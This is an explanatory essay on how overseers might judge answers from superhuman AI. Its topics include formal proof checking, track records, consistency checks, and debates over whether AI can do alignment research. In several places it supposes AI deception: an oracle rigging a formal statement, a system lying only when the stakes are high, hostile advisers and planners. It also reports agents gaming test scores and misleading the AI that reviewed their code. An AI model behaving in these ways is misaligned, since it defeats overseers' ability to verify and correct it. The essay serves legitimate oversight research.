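In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a far longer proof that nobody had read. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a formula called the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how far the number of primes strays from its estimated value. According to the hypothesis, all of these points, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line.

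On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

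A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions and describes how they tested each one.

| Condition | What could go wrong | How the checkers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | The code states an easier problem | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
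| The code compiles | Part of it is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof |
| The code proves that statement | It proves a different theorem | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | A faulty checker accepts a bad step | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Lean has had bugs, including one that could let a false proof through, so the variety of checkers matters. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28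 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose claim he was testing, so it helps that many other people repeated the work independently.

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It designed them for proofs that people check by reading, where errors can take years to surface.

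Checking a proof by machine is quick only with a powerful enough computer. A mathematician reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It compiled after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer who distrusted Anthropic would want to find such a computer elsewhere.

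### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

Lean can verify that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what people intended. The Xena post shows how easily the formal and intended statements can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean is false, though it looks right at first glance, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

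That mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof, so the kernel will reject every attempt. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the code had accidentally required a number to be both odd and even, the theorem would be trivially true because no number meets that condition, and a proof of it would pass immediately. An oracle could make such a mistake deliberately to get credit for a hard theorem.

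People therefore have to read the statement even when nobody has to read the proof, and for some theorems this is a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of its code define what the theorem means, and the mathematician who wrote the post had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would have made the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that made it easier to prove.

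People who accept an answer without being able to follow the reasons for it therefore still require a statement they can understand. This requirement would be harder to meet for a theorem about concepts the machine had invented, because people would have to learn those concepts from the definitions alone.

Even a familiar problem can have more than one version. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 AI agents reached the proof in 88 hours, and that the Lean version took 17 more. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which two of the institute's four official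 statements of the problem allow. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down without an outside force.

"Navier–Stokes solved" would describe either theorem, but the later one is stronger. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), treated OpenAI's result as a solution. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof needed analysis and verification. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had yet checked the later paper. A numerical certificate that is part of the evidence was still unpublished.

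Both theorems are about the equations, and neither implies that real water can reach infinite speed. An engineer would need measurements to find out when the equations stop describing water. Similarly, an oracle's formal proof that a bridge design is safe would apply to a real bridge only to the extent that its premises model steel, wind and traffic accurately.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release was much larger and had been checked much less. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as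 three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a similar figure, 42 per cent, for main results with a formal version. But according to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code never stated the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

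That leaves about 250 theorems whose code at least states the main result. For many of them, nobody had yet run the tests that the Riemann proof later passed, although the mathematician had no reason to expect failures. For papers without Lean code, readers have to find the mistakes themselves. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of these papers because of a sign error and revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results were released without full verification.

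OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish the papers, but the group said that taking part did not mean it had validated the results. By late November, the Riemann proof had the firmest outside confirmation of any of the year's famous claims. Outside confirmation of OpenAI's largest October claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, would take longer, because the usual review of a major result takes months or years.

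### A theorem without an explanation

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many published papers assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a valid proof would turn their conclusions into theorems even if nobody could follow it. A rule that accepted only proofs people can follow would delay those results.

But few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis, and an answer people already expect changes few of their decisions. Mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for its ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. The proof was so long, broad and rough that nobody could yet tell whether it contained either.

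People may still learn the ideas behind the proof. Anyone can study the 17 million lines, whereas in Yudkowsky's dialogue the oracle's proofs are destroyed after being checked. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods. Mathematicians are also working through a separate 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI. If it is correct, it may give them readable reasons why the same theorem is true.

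OpenAI's papers, which are written in ordinary prose, pose a similar problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. Poor writing may be to blame, in which case a better translator would help. OpenAI has promised to write more clearly in later releases and to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

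### What a record of correct answers shows

Nobody can prove that a drug will work or that a war will end by June. For questions like these, an overseer may have to decide whether to trust the oracle's answer based on how often it has been right before.

Forecasters usually give probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all the events in a tournament happen, someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards knowledge. It is the average, over all questions, of

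(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90 per cent to half the questions and 10 per cent to the rest scores 0.09. As with the counterfactual oracle's reward, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

AI systems have done well by such measures. In the summer 2025 round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a public forecasting site, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants. The questions in such tournaments have clear answers that become known within months.

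An overseer needs a longer record of correct answers when an error would do more harm. If an oracle's error rate is q, the chance that it answers n similar questions without a mistake is (1 − q)ⁿ. The doctor with eight treatments could tolerate an error rate of up to 17.5 per cent when the harm from a false answer was 4. Sixteen correct answers in a row are enough to support relying on the oracle in that case, because an oracle with a higher error rate would get all sixteen right less than one time in twenty. When the harm was 1,000, the tolerable error rate was just under one in a thousand, and the same standard requires about 3,400 correct answers in a row. A hospital might collect that many, but a government deciding whether to alter the atmosphere has no similar decisions to count.

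A track record is also less informative about rare events. Suppose an oracle gives each of 100 disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening, when the true chance is 3 per cent. About one time in five, at most one of the disasters will happen, and the oracle will look well calibrated even though it understated the danger by a factor of three.

For a one-off event, there may be no similar forecasts to average over. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whether anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. They gave it a 10 per cent chance. Alpöge's proof alone can't show whether they judged badly or were unlucky, because events that deserve a 10 per cent probability do happen one time in ten.

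As with the counterfactual oracle, nobody can score predictions about policies that are never adopted, or score predictions about the distant future in time to help. An oracle's track record therefore consists mostly of answers to short-term questions with clear results, while overseers may most want help with long-term questions about untried policies.

A record of correct answers gives no protection against a system that deceives people only when the stakes are high. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the oracle is such a system. It would answer ordinary questions exactly as an honest oracle does, so after a million correct answers to them the chance is still 10 per cent. The overseer could test the oracle with questions that seem high-stakes, but it might recognise the tests, as some models already recognise safety tests.

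### Contradictions and coherent falsehoods

An overseer can sometimes catch an error without waiting for the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed asking a system several related questions whose answers must obey a known rule. They applied the idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal judgements. For example:

- If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, its value stays the same when somebody rotates the board.
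- The probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 100 per cent.
- A world record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so the record that a system predicts for 2040 should not be slower than the one it predicts for 2030.

Researchers found inconsistencies in all three areas, including in a chess program that plays far better than any person. They could tell that the program was wrong about a position without knowing the position's correct value. If an oracle gives 70 per cent to an event and 50 per cent to its opposite, the total is 20 points too high, so at least one forecast is too high by at least 10 points. The overseer learns the minimum size of the error, but not which answer contains it.

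In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues went on to measure contradictions by the certain profit someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if that party wins. Somebody could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar, for a certain profit of at least 20 cents. Among the language models they tested, those with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores. This is useful because an overseer can check for contradictions immediately, but can't calculate a Brier score until the outcomes are known. The relationship might not last if developers trained models for consistency, since a model can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

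A system can be consistent and still be wrong. A chess program that rated every position as equal would always pass the rotation test. In the vault example, the human simulator, which reports what people would believe, would give a coherent account of a diamond that is no longer there. Questioning several copies of an oracle separately would expose careless improvisation, but not a false story that each copy could work out on its own.

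These checks are most useful when they connect an answer people can't verify to one they can. Suppose an oracle falsely reports that a fertiliser will do no damage over 20 years. If the damage starts with a change in the soil next month, the oracle must either give a false answer about next month's soil samples, which a laboratory can expose, or contradict itself. A dishonest oracle would do best to lie about things with no early signs, so the checks protect the overseer only if they find an observable consequence that the oracle can't explain away.

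### How laypeople choose experts

People already defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (such as qualifications), their interests and biases, and their past record.

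When two experts disagree, their arguments can help even a listener who understands little of them. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, the listener has some reason to believe the first. Debate between AI systems relies on this kind of evidence, which is weaker if training has made the systems good at sounding convincing.

Goldman argued that a hundred people who simply repeat what a guru tells them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would agree with it whether or not it was true. Likewise, a hundred copies of one oracle add no evidence beyond the answer of a single copy. Agreement between two oracles from different companies would be better evidence, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the oracles may make the same errors.

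He thought an expert's past record was the most promising kind of evidence, because laypeople can often check the expert's conclusions later even if they never learn the subject. Someone who knows no astronomy can't judge a calculation of the next eclipse, but can go outside on the predicted day and see whether the sky darkens. Past records have the limits already described, and many superhuman questions have no outcome that laypeople could check in this way.

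The evidence about a human expert also comes from several sources. A university awards the degree, rivals look for mistakes, and patients notice who gets better. But the company that built an oracle may supply its test results, the account of its aims and the computer on which outsiders check its work. The certifiers that Evans and colleagues propose would help, as long as the builder couldn't choose which questions they asked.

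### Unexplained medicines and unexplained diagnoses

The philosopher Alex John London defends some deference to machines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also made serious mistakes by relying on theories about how a treatment works. London would rather have careful tests of a diagnostic system's accuracy in the setting where doctors will use it than an explanation of how it works, and he argues that sacrificing accuracy for explanations could harm patients.

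Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. This was true in the records because the hospital sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the rule to send asthmatics home, without knowing why it was true, would have put them in great danger. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of rules that people could read.

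London's answer to this would be that doctors should have tested the system on the decision they meant to make, because accuracy at predicting deaths under existing care is not evidence of accuracy at deciding who needs care. But patients could have died in such a test, and reading the rule put no one at risk. Reasons are especially valuable when people can find a mistake by reading them and would otherwise discover it through the harm it causes.

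Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if a doctor recommends a treatment only because a machine ranked it highest, the patient can't weigh the reasons against her own priorities. She might, for example, accept a lower chance of survival to keep her voice. Aspirin posed less of a problem because doctors could tell patients what it would probably do to them without knowing how it worked. A machine's recommendation might be equally acceptable if it came with the likely results of each option.

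The comparison with medicines supports deference to oracles less than it seems to. A drug company can test one drug on thousands of people, and each pill has the same ingredients. An oracle's answers to different superhuman questions are more like different drugs, each new. If an oracle names a molecule and a trial then shows that it works, doctors can reasonably prescribe the molecule without understanding it, but they are relying on the trial for evidence that it works and on the oracle only to find the molecule.

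### Advice from an oracle that may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study how people defer to an adviser they have reason to distrust. The player has an adviser that is far stronger at chess than either side. The adviser is randomly chosen to be either friendly or anti-aligned, meaning that it tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which adviser they have.

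The designers would first train four AI systems together or in parallel: the player, the two kinds of adviser and an opponent that knows nothing about advisers. Human players could then replace the AI player. To see whether the advice has any influence, they would make the player choose a move before hearing from the adviser. The player could then keep that move or switch to one that the adviser suggests. The main result would be the lowest chance of the adviser being friendly at which the player still listens to it. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news for oracles than one of 20 per cent.

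Miller and colleagues consider a simple case in which a prize lies behind one of N doors and the player has no idea which. A friendly adviser names the right door, and an anti-aligned one names a wrong door. Following the advice wins whenever the adviser is friendly, while guessing wins one time in N. The player should therefore follow the advice if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 1/N, which is 12.5 per cent with eight doors.

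That low figure depends on wrong doors being empty rather than harmful. In the doctor's example, which also has eight options but where trusting a false answer means losing 4, an answer is worth trusting only if its chance of being true is above 82.5 per cent. Someone with nothing to lose, such as a chess player in a hopeless position, can reasonably defer even to an adviser who is probably hostile. The designers wanted to avoid such positions in their experiment, because following advice blindly in them teaches nothing about how to judge it.

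Suspicion also makes a friendly adviser less useful. The best move may look bizarre to a person, and an anti-aligned adviser can say anything that a friendly one can. A friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can recognise as good. The player then loses the superhuman moves even without a rule that answers must be understandable. Miller and colleagues suggest that if the best players followed only advice they could understand, this would be evidence that comprehensibility is the key to using powerful oracles safely.

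Users of the LessWrong forum tried a version of the game in 2023, with people playing both the honest and the lying advisers. They played too few games to establish which strategy works best, and the skill gap was far smaller than the one between a person and a superhuman program.

Chess may also make deceptive advisers look less dangerous than they are. An anti-aligned adviser has to earn the player's trust with good moves before it can exploit that trust with a bad one, and the good moves may leave the player in a position strong enough to win without further help. An investment fund has no such protection, because an adviser could give it nine excellent tips and then persuade it to stake all its gains on a bad one.

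## Plans and research proposals: can a checkable answer be powerful enough?

An overseer could avoid following ruinous advice by acting only on plans that people can check. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that no such plan would be powerful enough to save the world.

Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five more will have one, and that sooner or later somebody will run one that nobody controls. He calls a use of AI "pivotal" if it prevents this. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers use for training. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it shows roughly how much power a pivotal use would need. He thinks an AI restricted to harmless tasks would not help.

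His argument about checking has five steps:

1. People would not need an AI for a pivotal plan that they could already carry out themselves. A pivotal plan from an AI must therefore rely on facts that people don't know.
2. The plan takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. People therefore can't work out all the plan's effects in advance.
4. If people can't work out a plan's effects, they can't check the plan.
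5. So there is no pivotal plan that people could check first and then safely carry out.

Yudkowsky does not state step 4 separately, but his conclusion depends on it. His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

Step 1 is about followable reasons, since people who lack the facts can't see why the plan would work. Steps 2 and 3 are about foreseeable consequences, and step 4 moves from those to checkable answers. None of the steps is about whether people could understand the plan itself, and a medieval craftsman might understand every instruction for building the air conditioner.

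Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky describes an understandable answer that would be decisive. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work reliably, he thinks they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to a change in neural networks, most of which used a complicated function called a sigmoid for decades. Researchers later found that networks with many layers learn much better with max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A child could learn that rule, and a programmer can test whether it works better by training one network with each function.

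An oracle might be able to write such a textbook, but readers could understand every page and still not know whether its safety methods would work on a superintelligence. People would lose little by requiring a plan of this kind to be understandable, but they would have to give it up if they also required it to be checked and had no safe way to check it.

### Does checking require foresight?

Step 4 is too strong as a general rule, because people often check things without foreseeing all their effects. The medieval craftsman could build the air conditioner and feel whether it cools the air. He could also learn some of the missing physics by squeezing air in a cylinder and noticing that it gets warmer. A plan may rely on facts that people don't know when the AI proposes it, but they can test some of those facts before they act.

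Checks may still miss something serious. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chemicals called CFCs, which were neither flammable nor very poisonous. Anybody could confirm that the machines worked, but the original checks covered only the questions people thought to ask. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

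How much checking is enough depends on which effects people need to rule out. Yudkowsky sets a low standard and would accept a pivotal plan with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. An overseer applying this standard has to rule out mass death, but doesn't have to predict what the plan will do to wages or the weather. Asking a trustworthy reporter whether people will still be alive in five years serves the same purpose.

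However, it is much harder to rule out even one kind of effect if the planner wants to cause it. Suppose that a plan could kill people in a hundred different ways, and that the overseers would notice 99 of them. If a plan would accidentally kill people in one of these ways, and each is equally likely, the overseers will miss the danger one time in a hundred. A hostile planner that knows what they look for will always choose the way they would miss.

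Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't guarantee they had foreseen all the effects of a plan by a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. His argument is strong against plans from an AI that may be hostile, but weaker against plans from a truthful oracle that answers follow-up questions, because the overseers can ask it about the effects they fear most.

### Many contributions instead of one decisive plan

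Christiano replied in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from people, but thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, about checking. He says experience in research and development shows that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples, and adds that his main hopes do not depend on this point.

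He also rejects the idea that some single plan has to be pivotal. AI systems that do what people want could lower the danger by advancing safety research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. Suppose that a hundred such contributions each remove 2 per cent of the remaining risk. Together they leave

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent of the original risk, although no contribution did much by itself. Each might be small enough for people to check. The calculation assumes that the contributions work independently, so that one mistake does not undo many of them.

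The two also disagree about how much people can learn from failure. Yudkowsky stresses that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a mistake would kill everyone. Christiano accepts this but thinks that experiments on weaker systems can teach people a lot beforehand. He expects early powerful AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would at first include many people. Yudkowsky doubts that skills learned in safe, cheap training would be enough for a pivotal plan, and people could not learn the real task through a million failed attempts.

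Christiano points out a weakness in his own position. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product fails without the fix. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving the safety problem, so they may not see the failures that would force them to solve it.

### Flaws that buyers don't look for

In 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to the question of how easily people can check things. He looked around his house at his keyboard, desk, chair, refrigerator and other purchases. He expected that researching any one of them closely would usually reveal a flaw that made his life worse, which he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know about these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them.

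One of his examples is a chair and screen that force him to hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later, and has to work out why. Another is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools its own machinery with air from the room and blows that air outside, so warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the machine feels cold air, as the medieval craftsman would, but learns nothing about the leak.

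Wentworth expects the same to happen if people hand over safety research to AI. They would get work that looked good in the ways they thought to check. He still thinks delegation has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

Several people objected that Wentworth's examples show that checking isn't always easy, but Christiano had claimed only that it is easier than producing. If designing a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours and examining one thoroughly takes 100, checking is a hundred times easier than designing, but a buyer who spends an hour in a shop will still miss a great deal. The buyer is still better off than if they had tried to build one. A hidden flaw is a reason not to buy only if the buyer has a better alternative.

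Wentworth replied that with a dangerous AI, a single property people can't check is enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it. This seems right, and it is compatible with Christiano's claim. People can gain a lot from products they check badly when the worst flaw causes a sore neck or a high electricity bill, but they can't rely on the same level of checking when one missed flaw could kill them.

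Examples from NP are weak evidence about problems in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. For example, if a shopper asks which refrigerator is best for her, given what she will value over many years, nobody knows how to write a program that recognises the right answer. Even a formal proof that one refrigerator is best would not settle the question, because she could not tell whether its assumptions about her values were correct.

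One objection was that the refrigerator example confuses a vague question with a hard computation. Counting all the night rosters that satisfy a hospital's rules is probably outside NP, but the question is exact, and a verifier with little computing power can check an oracle's count using the sum-check method. The refrigerator question has no exact answer until somebody decides what "best" means, and the shopper can't settle that with faster computers or better proof methods.

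Someone choosing a refrigerator could turn part of her decision into exact questions, such as whether it fits a gap 60 centimetres wide or uses less than 150 kilowatt-hours a year. She can check the answers, but they cover only what she thought to include. An overseer can similarly turn "Is this plan good?" into a list of tests and still leave out the one that matters. A long list helps more against accidental flaws than against a planner that has read the list and can work around it.

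Wentworth agreed that people could test his claim by researching a random selection of goods, but said it would take a lot of work. Some checks also take a long time no matter how much anyone spends on them. One participant pointed out that companies had to build supersonic airliners and zeppelins and put them into service before anybody learned they were poor investments.

### Using AI for alignment research

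Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a practical test case for this dispute. Christiano hopes AI will help with it, and developers already use AI for parts of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts the work by how people can judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
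| Improving a number | See whether the number went up | A training method that lowers a model's score on tests for deception |
| Normal science, including mathematics | Run experiments, test predictions or check proofs | A theory of when models deceive people |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | A judgement that all the evidence together makes a new system safe to release |

Research is conceptual in this sense if experiments and proofs don't help much in judging it, regardless of how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity required a huge change in how physicists thought, but it doesn't count because they could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much worse one in philosophy, political argument and speculation about the distant future.

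Carlsmith therefore suggests starting with research that people can test. AIs could do much of this research, including experiments on methods for judging work that people can't test, such as debate and tools for reading a model's internal activity. They could also study whether a model that is reliable on checkable tasks stays reliable on others. People would then judge a piece of conceptual work partly by the system that produced it. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods can help people check research. He finds it hard to see how any of them would let typical online crowdworkers judge new research in string theory.

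A critic of this division argues that ordinary science also depends on judgements that experiments alone can't settle. When he looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to each other, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He thinks the lower figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells and wrongly assuming that reabsorption removed it. If so, repeating the experiment would give the same misleading number.

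Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests the mistake, researchers can test for it. The critic agreed but raised a different question, whether the paper is missing anything important. If an AI names a missing idea, people can usually check whether it matters, but if the AI finds nothing missing, they have nothing to check. The overseer of the hospital roster had the same difficulty with the claim that no cheaper roster existed.

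### When a test can judge the work

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried out AI researchers on problems that already had tests. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each one, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

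Each method received a score from three to five tests of the same behaviour. For one test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three test scores, which is the cube root of their product. If a method achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by improving on only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

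For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test to improve on, the results did not carry over in this way.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven behaviours, but could not test and revise it. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. Their winning method had the highest score of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score.

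People could find out that these methods worked without following the reasoning behind them. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to check by rerunning each one. Every agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing the result, and a second AI compared the paper with the code. This left a record that people could understand, but methods won on their test results.

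The experiment supports Christiano's view for problems that have good tests, since people accepted methods they had neither invented nor studied. But the tests measure only how a model behaves during deception tests, and a lower score doesn't establish that the model will be honest when nobody can detect deception. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no test.

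Some agents cheated even on these well-defined tasks, and the researchers confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by luck. Others tried to copy the format of the tests or mislead the AI that approved their code. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm suspected cases. The agents ran on the same model, so the checker could share their blind spots. A more determined cheat might also have avoided suspicion.

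In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for overseers less capable than the system they oversee. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of score that the researchers reported, and the result covers only the ten behaviours.

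### When only experts can judge the work

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the main questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model has learned to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

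They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signals would help. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

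AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewing system never accepted a paper. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. This is only weak evidence that AI can check research better than it can produce it because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would never accept a bad paper, but it would be useless for finding good research.

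The authors could judge these papers confidently because they had spent months on the same questions and had their own answers. Nobody would be in that position with a superhuman question. Ordinary reviewers are less reliable. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the review.

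The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, which would make their work harder to judge. Experts easily recognised these papers as bad, but the worry is that a wrong paper could persuade them.

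### Adding up the evidence

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. At each stage, the research has to produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own aims.

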